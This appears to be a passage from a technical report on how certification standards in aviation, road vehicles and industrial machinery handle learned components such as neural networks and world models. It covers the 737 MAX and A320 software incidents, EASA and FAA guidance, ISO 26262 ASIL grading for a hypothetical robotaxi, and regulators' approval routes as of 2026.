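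The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been involved enough with MCAS, and did not know enough about it, to assess Boeing's proposals independently. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known of problems and had not reported them to the FAA.

### The A320 action of November 2025

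JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising in smooth air on 30 October 2025 when its nose dropped. The NTSB's preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), states that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigator BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably began as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer to another.

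On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The vulnerability affected one type of flight-control computer when it ran software version L104, a safety improvement intended to protect against loss of control in flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order of 28 November, states that in the worst case an unwanted movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next passenger flight. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, this temporarily grounded half the world's A320-family fleet. Industry sources told The National (2025) that the remedy for about two-thirds of the affected aircraft was to return to the previous software.

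Engineers already knew that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Three channels can make the same calculation, so that the two that agree override the one with the flipped bit. Programmers can also store critical values three times, as Daniels's team did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. Daniels suspects that the L104 software introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it did too little to protect its own data.

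Daniels presents this as a guess, and in May 2026 the NTSB was still investigating. In July, EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Thales, which made the computer, said it complied with Airbus's specifications and that the software behind the function was not Thales's responsibility. If Daniels is right, the weakness lay in the design and in the decision about what needed protection, and testing the code against its requirements might not have revealed it.

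### What the record proves

Investigators have found few coding errors in flight software, which is the best evidence that the assurance process works. Redundancy cannot easily explain this, because redundant computers can share a flaw, as the three on the Qantas aircraft did. Careful pilots cannot explain it either, because recovering from a coding error still leaves an incident to investigate. Requirements-based tests and structural coverage analysis are designed to find these errors. The evidence is incomplete, however, because some faults never cause a visible incident and others, like the 777's, go unnoticed for years.

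The low number of crashes is much harder to credit to DO-178C, because other factors could also explain it. Airliners change slowly, and Rushby notes that their generations are 10 or 20 years apart, which leaves time to update the standard. A small number of experienced companies build the systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. Detailed investigations of accidents and incidents influence later designs and rules. Backup systems and trained pilots contained the upsets in 2005 and 2008, and the autopilot contained the one in 2025. There is also no control group, because no comparable fleet of airliners flies with software developed outside the standard.

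The 737 MAX is the closest thing to an experiment, though a poor one, in relying on software assurance when several other protections are weak. Its MCAS flight-control software relied on one sensor, Boeing had not told airline pilots about it before the first crash, and the regulator understood it poorly. Two aircraft crashed even though the software had no known coding error.

Rushby also worries that some of these supports are weakening. Companies have outsourced software work to places without a tradition of aviation safety, and manufacturers supervise their subcontractors less closely than before. Some of the flaws described in incident reports are so bad that Rushby wonders how the software passed DO-178B.

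The absence of crashes is only weak statistical evidence of a very low failure rate. One event in 28 million hours, as in the Qantas case, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The A320 family has about 11,300 aircraft. If each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, the fleet would need about 88 years to accumulate those hours.

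Rushby offers a way to reason about what the process might be achieving. Call a program perfect if it would never suffer a safety failure, however long it ran. Perfection in this sense is stricter than correctness, because it is judged against what the requirements should have been. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the program is imperfect and demand enough random testing to show that its probability of failure is below a threshold, typically 10⁻³. Aviation authorities in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so their case for safety depends entirely on the probability that the program is imperfect. For the record to prove a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, the software process would have to leave no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous flaw.

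Rushby doubts that the process does so well. Known incidents suggest that recent software fails at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive whole-system testing, for which software developers claim no credit, and this might be enough to bring the second factor down to 10⁻³. In that case, the first factor need only be about 10⁻⁴, or one chance in 10,000 of a flaw. Rushby admits that the calculation is rough and that, among other simplifications, it ignores the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. Still, on these figures the process could be a hundred thousand times weaker than the absence of crashes first suggests. Rushby concludes that it seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

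Much of the record also predates the current standard, DO-178C, which dates from the end of 2011. The 777's software, for example, followed DO-178A with some of the changes then planned for DO-178B. A robotaxi maker who cites the record is therefore relying on several editions of the standard, and on the aviation industry's habits, which the maker may not share.

### What a learned model lacks

The best-supported reading of the record is that the certification process is good at making code do what its requirements call for. That would help the robotaxi's maker with the program that runs the world model, because the program does arithmetic in a prescribed order and can have ordinary written requirements. It would help much less with the model's predictions, which come from learned numbers and mostly have no written requirements.

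After the Qantas accident, investigators could identify the rule that failed, the 1.2-second hold, and explain which inputs defeated it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the ATSB could tell passengers that the same type of accident would not happen again. If the robotaxi's model loses track of a cyclist who passes behind a van, engineers have no such rule to correct, because no line in the model specifies how long a hidden cyclist should stay in the latent state. They can add recordings of hidden cyclists and retrain, but this may change other predictions too, and without a written requirement they have no agreed standard for judging whether the new behaviour is right.

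MCAS, the flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, depended mainly on the angle of attack, the position of the flaps and whether the autopilot was on. Experienced engineers wrote its requirements and still got them wrong. The requirements for a robotaxi's world model are likely to be harder to get right, because the model has to represent a whole street.

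## How aviation authorities treat learned components

Aviation authorities face the same problem as the robotaxi's engineers when a company wants to put a neural network in an aircraft. DO-178C requires developers to check software against written requirements, but most of a network's behaviour comes from data. EASA in Europe and the FAA in the United States both intend to keep DO-178C for the program that runs the network and to ask for new evidence about the network itself. They differ on what that evidence should focus on, and they have no agreed guidance for a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

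### The gap in the existing standards

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that publishes DO-178C as ED-12C, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. Before drafting a new standard, the committee examined why the existing ones were inadequate. It set out its findings in SAE International's 61-page *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as the statement of concerns.

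In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the problem from the point of view of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Reviewers cannot match an individual weight to the requirement it meets, so traceability fails. Structural coverage does not help either, because a single test can exercise every neuron. DO-178C relies on these two checks to find unintended functions, so an applicant with a network needs another way to look for them.

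The committee was also concerned that gaps in training data can lead to unforeseen behaviour. It asked what happens when a component with a statistical error rate passes its output to conventional systems that are not designed for one.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the missing evidence learning assurance. Under its definition, the applicant takes planned, systematic steps to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The learned part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise, performing about as well on new data as on its training data, and be robust to noise and unusual conditions.

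Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA and the joint committee add a second V for the learned part, making the drawing a W. The committee's draft standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, describes the process in detail. One example of a learned component is a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists this use, visual traffic detection, among those EASA is considering, most of which involve interpreting images.

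The process starts with the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment, which is largely unchanged. System engineers then allocate requirements to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the camera, one requirement might be to detect a light aircraft 3 kilometres away in at least 97% of images, in daylight and clear air. Daylight and clear air are part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions of use. Someone must check that the requirements are correct and complete before the network can be judged against them.

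The next step is data management. The team sets quality criteria, collects and labels images, and divides them into one set to train the network, one to compare versions during development, and one to test the final version. EASA expects the applicant to show that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the intended conditions. A dataset with hardly any images of an aircraft close to a low sun fails its requirements even if the network scores well on it.

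The developers then train the network and record enough to trace each version back to its data and training run. EASA prefers the applicant to rely as little as possible on the training software. An applicant who claims credit for the software has to qualify it.

Verification of the trained model uses data held out from training. EASA asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. The simplest such bound comes from the test set. If the network misses the aircraft in 200 of 10,000 test images, its measured miss rate is 2%, and its true miss rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. That would satisfy the 97% requirement, but only if the images are an independent and representative sample of what the camera will see. Ten thousand successive frames from one flight would be much weaker evidence, even with the same measured miss rate. MLEAP, a research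 project backed by EASA, has studied practical ways to measure generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data. EASA is also following work on formal proofs, such as those produced for the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

Finally, programmers implement the frozen network on the aircraft's computer. Training usually takes place on powerful machines with software unsuitable for an aircraft, so the flight version may store its weights with fewer digits or do the arithmetic in a different order. The applicant must show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour. From this point, DO-178C applies to the software and its counterpart DO-254 to the electronics, both unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the team must wait until after integration to check that the installed version matches the trained one, because examining individual software or hardware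 items cannot confirm this.

The frozen network is therefore a design that the programmers must reproduce. They can satisfy DO-178C by reproducing a poor network exactly, just as the spoiler software in the earlier example correctly implemented an incomplete requirement. Evidence that the network itself is good enough has to come from the V for the learned part.

### What the draft standard leaves out

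*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, limits the first issue of the draft standard to supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. Training must take place offline, before the system enters service, and the model cannot adapt afterwards. An applicant cannot use this issue if the hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C.

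The committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA set the same limit in its own guidance, saying it would at first accept only applications whose learned parts contain no items at those levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to the lack of operating experience with learned components and of accepted techniques for assuring them at the highest levels. EASA intends to revisit the limit as techniques improve.

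It also does not allow a learned component to be given a lower assurance level simply because it is one part of a larger system. A maker therefore cannot justify a Level D process for a network by describing it as a small contributor to a critical function.

The techniques that might justify lifting the limit are far from settled, though the limit does not rest on a proof that a network can never be safe enough for Level A. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research from 2021 to 2024, calls for new AI-specific standards and finds that certification processes need significant advances.

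The draft also leaves how people interact with a learned system, and how to protect it from attack, to separate reports. Protection from attack matters for world models because Parmar's case relies partly on attacks such as the sticker on the road sign.

Even this narrow standard is late, so applicants today have only a draft to follow and few examples of how to apply it. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as in development that month. EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked examples are due in June 2027, as is a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

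### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has also begun to write its own rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

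The proposal classifies systems by how much they leave to people, separately from their design assurance levels. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person. At AI Level 2, it works with a person, who oversees its decisions. At AI Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, it may operate with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later.

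EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and consulted on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and AI Level 3, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are guidance, and this issue is still a proposal.

EASA did not mention any change to its limit on Levels A and B when it announced the two documents. Adding AI Level 3 does not imply a change, because a system can run unattended and still be unable to do much harm. Applicants should plan for the limit to remain, and confirm this with EASA before spending money on a Level B programme.

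EASA's announcements did not mention world models. World models fall within the agency's broad definition of AI, which Waller says covers systems that generate predictions as well as decisions, but the guidance divides AI by how a system learns. A world model that produces camera images looks like generative AI. One that outputs only a latent state is harder to classify, and its maker would need EASA to decide which guidance applies.

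Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules. EASA can use its concept papers to set special conditions for a single project, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals on this basis by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that systems that warn of a runway overrun would probably come first, followed by traffic detection. Both alert a pilot, who decides what to do.

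### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA began with an actual product. Where a product raises a question that current guidance does not answer, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed solution in a document called an issue paper. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours using existing certification methods wherever they work and starting with functions that can do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and gives priority to learned AI.

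Collins Aerospace used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Aircraft could already calculate this altitude with a conventional algorithm, but it needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the function was assigned to Level D. Collins and the FAA therefore chose it to work out what evidence a network requires without putting a flight at risk.

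Collins first sent the FAA a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. It explained where the training data came from, how the company selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings it used in training. It also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

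Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network had to meet the same level as conventional software doing the same job, even though it was only a component of a larger program. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who described the Collins project and concluded from it, "I don’t think we need to reinvent assurance." Ford thinks engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology produces it.

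The case supports that view only at the bottom of the scale, because the objectives that suit a network least, such as structural coverage, do not apply at Level D. Engineers could also use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test input, but no such algorithm exists for what a cyclist will do behind a van. The FAA is less optimistic than Ford. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

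### The FAA's objection to the draft standard

The FAA takes part in the committee, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft.

There is a good argument that development records give less assurance for a trained network than for conventional code, which reviewers can also read. A team can document every image and every training run and still produce a network that misses aircraft near a low sun. Training the same design again from different random starting weights produces a different network, though the paperwork for the two may be almost identical.

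But tests of the finished model also depend on the development process. If the camera's test images came from the same flights as its training images, the network might score well because it had learned the backgrounds. Only the team's data-collection records would reveal the problem. EASA (2026) wrote more generally, in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

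The disagreement is partly about emphasis. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, and it includes verification of the trained model. EASA's guidance also concentrates on the frozen version. The FAA lists six properties, one of which concerns the data, and expects applicants to turn them into requirements and then demonstrate them on the deployed system. The right-hand column below applies the six properties to the robotaxi's world model.

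| Property | What the FAA means by it | What it would involve for the robotaxi's model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Comparing predicted and recorded positions, since the recordings contain no correct latent state |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Stating what the model should do on a flooded street if the domain excludes floods |
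| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model is in use | Separate figures for the first and the thirtieth step of a rollout |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Checking, for example, that events predicted at 90% happen about nine times in ten |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Measuring how far a small change in one camera frame shifts the 64 scores |
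| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Covering the street scenes in the domain, which nobody can list in full |

All six are fairly easy to specify for the cruise-level adviser because its output is an altitude. Precision and completeness are the hardest to specify for the world model, because precision requires a correct answer to compare with and completeness requires a description of every valid input. Even good figures for all six would not show whether the remaining errors change which manoeuvre is selected.

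Until the authorities agree, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence to sell in both markets. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether, and advise companies to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements.

### What an on-board world model would meet today

EASA and the FAA do not approve road vehicles, so suppose the robotaxi's maker adapted its design for an uncrewed air taxi and applied for approval now. The world model would still compare 64 manoeuvres ten times a second.

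In Europe, the application would probably fail on the assurance level. If a wrong prediction could cause the aircraft to hit a building, the failure condition would be catastrophic and the function would start at Level A. The draft standard does not cover Level A, and EASA has said it will not accept learned components at that level for now. Even if the maker had excellent test results, there would be no agreed standard for judging whether they were enough.

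For a less dangerous use, at Level C, the maker could meet the ban on adaptation by freezing the weights. The latent state would still change with every camera frame, but this does not alter what the model has learned. The maker could also argue that the training was supervised, since each recording shows what happened next. That argument is weaker for the latent state, which has no correct value in any recording, and it fails for any part of the planner trained by reinforcement learning. With no pilot on board, the aircraft would also fall under AI Level 3, for which EASA has only the proposed guidance of June 2026.

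In the United States, the maker could ask the FAA for an issue paper, and the agency's approach does not explicitly rule out world models. But the Collins agreement would be a weak precedent because it covers a small network that advises a pilot, while the air taxi would act on its model's predictions with nobody on board to reject a bad one.

The maker would have a better chance with a more modest product, such as a display that shows a pilot where nearby aircraft are likely to be in 30 seconds. If the safety assessment put that display at Level D, the maker could follow the route Collins took and compare each prediction with where the aircraft went.

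## Assigning an assurance level in a vehicle or robot

Cars and factory robots already have their own grading schemes, so the robotaxi's maker does not have to use aviation's. The scheme for electronics and software in road vehicles comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety (safety when something malfunctions). Like the aviation process, it starts with harm to people and works back to the parts that could cause it.

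### How ISO 26262 sets a grade

Engineers first list hazardous events, then rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. A hazardous event combines something the vehicle does wrong with a situation in which that could hurt someone, such as failing to brake while a pedestrian is crossing. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the classes for each rating. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in that situation, from E0 to E4. Controllability is how easily someone can still prevent the harm, from C0 to C3, where C3 means difficult or impossible.

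Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the standard's grid of 36 combinations, and simple addition gives the same results:

S + E + C = 10 → D, 9 → C, 8 → B, 7 → A, 6 or less → QM

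A zero on any of the three scales takes the event out of the standard altogether.

Exposure depends on the situation, not on how often the fault occurs. For a model that sometimes loses track of pedestrians, exposure is based on how often pedestrians are near the car. A maker therefore cannot lower the grade by claiming that its model is reliable, which the evidence still has to show.

For each event, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not drive into a pedestrian for whom it could have stopped". They then give each component the highest ASIL among the goals it helps meet.

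### Three errors in the robotaxi's model

The robotaxi has no driver and travels at up to 50 km/h. Three of the many possible errors in its world model show how the grading works.

In the first case, a child walks behind a parked van and the child's position drops out of the latent state. The model predicts an empty lane, so the manoeuvre that keeps the car at 50 km/h gets the best score. If the child reappears six metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 44 km/h, even if it starts braking at 7 m/s² within a fifth of a second.

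The model can also mispredict another driver's behaviour. Suppose the robotaxi is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car, and the model predicts that the other driver, who has right of way, will slow down, but the driver does not. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react needs about 28 metres to stop. If the robotaxi turns with a shorter gap, the other car hits it in the side.

The third error is in the model's prediction of the robotaxi's own braking. The model was trained mostly on dry roads, so it predicts that the car can slow at 7 m/s² and stop from 50 km/h in about 14 metres. On wet leaves the car slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 24 metres. At the point where the model predicted it would stop, the car is still moving at 33 km/h and could hit someone on the crossing.

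| Model error | Severity | Exposure | ASIL if a driver could usually intervene (C2) | ASIL with no driver (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a pedestrian behind a van | S3 | E4 | C | D |
| Expects an oncoming driver to slow down | S3 | E4 | C | D |
| Expects dry-road braking on wet leaves | S3 | E3 | B | C |

These ratings involve judgement. An engineer could defend S2 for an impact at 33 km/h, which would lower the last row to ASIL B. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives a method and example results for making such choices more consistently, but only for collision hazards of motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The last row hardly affects the result here, because the world model serves all three safety goals and takes the highest grade among them, ASIL D. This assumes nothing else in the car would catch the model's error.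 A separately verified monitor might justify a lower grade.

Exposure is the rating most open to manipulation. Pedestrians near the car are common in a city and rate E4. A child in dark clothing, behind a white van, in rain, at dusk, might rate E1, and the same fatal error would drop from ASIL D to ASIL A. ISO 26262 warns engineers against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL falls. The warning matters more for learned models than for ordinary electronics, because learned models often fail on unusual combinations like this one, and a team that has found one will be tempted to rate it as a separate, rare event.

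The standard's guidance on exposure is also written for private motorists. Suppose a situation arises once in 600 hours of driving. Someone who drives 300 hours a year meets it every other year, which is E1. A robotaxi on the road for 4,000 hours a year meets it about seven times, which is closer to E2. For an uncontrollable, fatal event, moving from E1 to E2 raises the grade from A to B. The grid has no rating for fleet size, although a fleet of 1,000 such cars, all running the same model, would meet the situation about 18 times a day.

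The maker's off-board simulator needs a separate assessment, even if it is built from the same network, because it can cause harm indirectly by letting a dangerous software release pass its tests. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends basing a world model's validation on its intended use rather than its model class. ISO 26262 similarly bases the grade on the safety goal, regardless of the technology.

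### The credit for a driver

The automotive scheme differs most from aviation's in its controllability rating, which is also the factor that most changes the result for a driverless car. According to Electronic Design, the rating refers to control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics. Each step down the scale lowers the ASIL by one grade. If the missing-pedestrian error occurred in a driver-assistance system, and nearly every driver could be expected to brake in time, the rating would be C1 and the grade ASIL B. In a driverless car, the same error by the same network is at ASIL D.

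This change can be easy to miss in a supplier's certificate. If a prediction network was developed to ASIL B for a car with a driver, the evidence from that work is not enough for a robotaxi, even if the network's weights are unchanged.

The maker might claim credit for what other people would do, since the standard's definition of controllability includes others involved. It might argue that the oncoming driver would brake or that the child would jump clear. The first argument works only if the gap is long enough, and few assessors would accept the second. Staff in a remote control room are no better able to prevent the collision. A British paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the automated system keeps driving. A remote assistant cannot stop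 a car that is two seconds from a collision.

Aviation engineers also give credit for human intervention, but they do so within the severity rating, as Boeing did with MCAS. ISO 26262 at least requires engineers to record their assumption about human intervention as a separate rating, where a reviewer can challenge it.

Two more differences make it unsafe to treat ASIL D as the road equivalent of Level A. A design assurance level is generally not lowered because a situation is rare, whereas a fatal, uncontrollable event on the road can rate as low as ASIL A if the situation is rare enough. But the automotive scale is stricter about the number of deaths. One death is enough for S3, the highest severity class, while an aircraft failure that kills a few people is normally classed as hazardous, which leads to Level B.

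### Harm without a malfunction

The ASIL D just assigned is problematic because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a world model that loses track of a child behind a van may be working exactly as its developers built it. In that case, the camera and computer have no faults and the program does its arithmetic correctly, but the resulting numbers no longer represent the child.

Such cases fall under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality". It covers functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a design that does what its makers intended, and the triggering conditions that expose them, such as a low sun or a van parked near a crossing. All three of the robotaxi's errors could result from either a malfunction or a functional insufficiency. For example, ISO 26262 applies if the car misjudges its braking distance because a memory fault corrupted a weight, but ISO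 21448 applies if the cause was too few wet leaves in the training data, even though the pedestrian suffers the same injury.

ISO 21448 uses severity and controllability to decide which events need work, but it assigns no ASIL. The maker sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of a given type of collision, and then a validation target, such as the amount of driving or simulation needed to show that the car meets that criterion. The work aims to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. For a learned model, the search is the harder part because there is no code to read for clues.

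Accurate prediction also doesn't do this analysis for the engineers. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with collisions. An assessor needs to know how much less safe the car becomes as visibility gets worse, and at what point it should stop driving. Zou points out that the model usually doesn't include the operating limits and assumptions behind such an answer. The robotaxi's engineers would have to state them separately and test the model against them.

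So the maker can use the hazard table for both standards, but the letter in its last column strictly applies only to malfunctions. It sets how thoroughly to develop the program and the computer that run the model. Mispredictions are probably the larger danger, and for those the maker uses the same severity ratings but chooses its own target.

### A robot arm beside a worker

Suppose a robot arm passes parts to a worker at a bench. Its world model predicts where the worker's hands will be over the next half second, and the arm plans its path around them. On one cycle, the model wrongly predicts that a hand will withdraw, and the arm crushes it against a metal fixture.

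Machinery engineers commonly grade such a function with ISO 13849-1, which has performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. They judge whether the injury would be slight and reversible or serious (S1 or S2), whether people are exposed seldom or often (F1 or F2), and whether people have a realistic chance of avoiding the harm (P1 or P2). A crushed hand is S2, and a worker who reaches in on every cycle is F2. If the arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, the worker may be able to pull away, which gives P1 and performance level d. At a metre a second, the arm covers 20 centimetres in the fifth of a second that a person takes to react, which gives P2 and level e.

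The chance to avoid harm resembles controllability on the road, but with a robot arm, the person expected to avoid the harm is the worker who would be hurt, and that worker cannot steer the machine. Automation removes the driver from a robotaxi, but the worker is still beside the arm, so slowing it down to give the worker more time to move away can still lower the required assurance level.

Performance level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and level e to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Some machine builders instead use IEC 62061, whose safety integrity levels (SILs) 2 and 3 cover the same two ranges. Engineers calculate these rates from hardware failures and control software errors through the development process, much as in aviation. A learned predictor that misjudges one hand movement in 10,000 would be wrong about once every 33 hours at 300 cycles an hour. If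 each of those errors were dangerous, the rate would be 0.03 per hour, about 30,000 times the upper limit for level d. This is one reason robot builders usually assign the safety function to a conventional scanner or speed limit and give the predictor no safety function.

### What the standards ask of learned parts

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. For instance, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards, so a manufacturer needs a table like the robotaxi's before applying it.

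The specification covers safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis, operation and development tools. But according to its introduction, uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification therefore concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument.

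Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through such an argument for a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide, at the vehicle level, how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then work out the permitted chance of missing any one sign from the number a car is likely to pass. Next, they use the camera frame rate and worst-case braking to set a requirement that the network detect and correctly locate a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits the error in a sign's position to 1.2 metres.

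This reasoning connects a harm to a number that a test can check, which is more than most discussions of learned components do. But the last step is weaker than it looks. A network that never detects one sign in 20, perhaps because ivy covers part of it, and detects all the others in every frame also scores 95%. The car would drive through that junction every time. To rule this out, the requirement would need to limit misses per sign as well as per frame.

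The American standards body UL first published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. It also requires an independent assessment of that case. Much of the text consists of prompts, which are hazards, weak arguments and common mistakes that the maker must either address or justify not addressing. For machine learning, these include the quality of the training data and how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. UL 4600 does not set a minimum level of road performance. The prompts help a thorough team notice omissions, but they do not specify how strong the answer to each must be.

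### Who accepts the evidence

An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified it. Different bodies oversee robotaxis and robot arms, and in some places no one has to approve them before sale.

| Product | Who decides before use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Aviation authority | No agreed route for learned parts at Levels A and B |
| Robotaxi in the EU | Vehicle approval authority | EU rules in force, UN regulation pending |
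| Robotaxi in the United States | The maker, with permits in some states | No federal safety standard for the driving system |
| Robot arm in the EU | Usually the maker | New regulation applies from 20 January 2027 |

In Europe, an approval authority examines a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. The EU has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They require makers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian summary of EU law, explains that the scheme is for small series, with a limit on registrations of each vehicle type. An amendment in force since March 2026 removed the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale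 deployment* (2026), but not for robotaxis on city streets.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader set of rules, the first global ones for automated driving systems. The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the binding version. The companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries such as the United States, China and Canada each decide whether to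 turn it into national law. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Both UN texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after sale. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An ASIL can therefore support the manufacturer's safety case, but reaching one does not secure approval.

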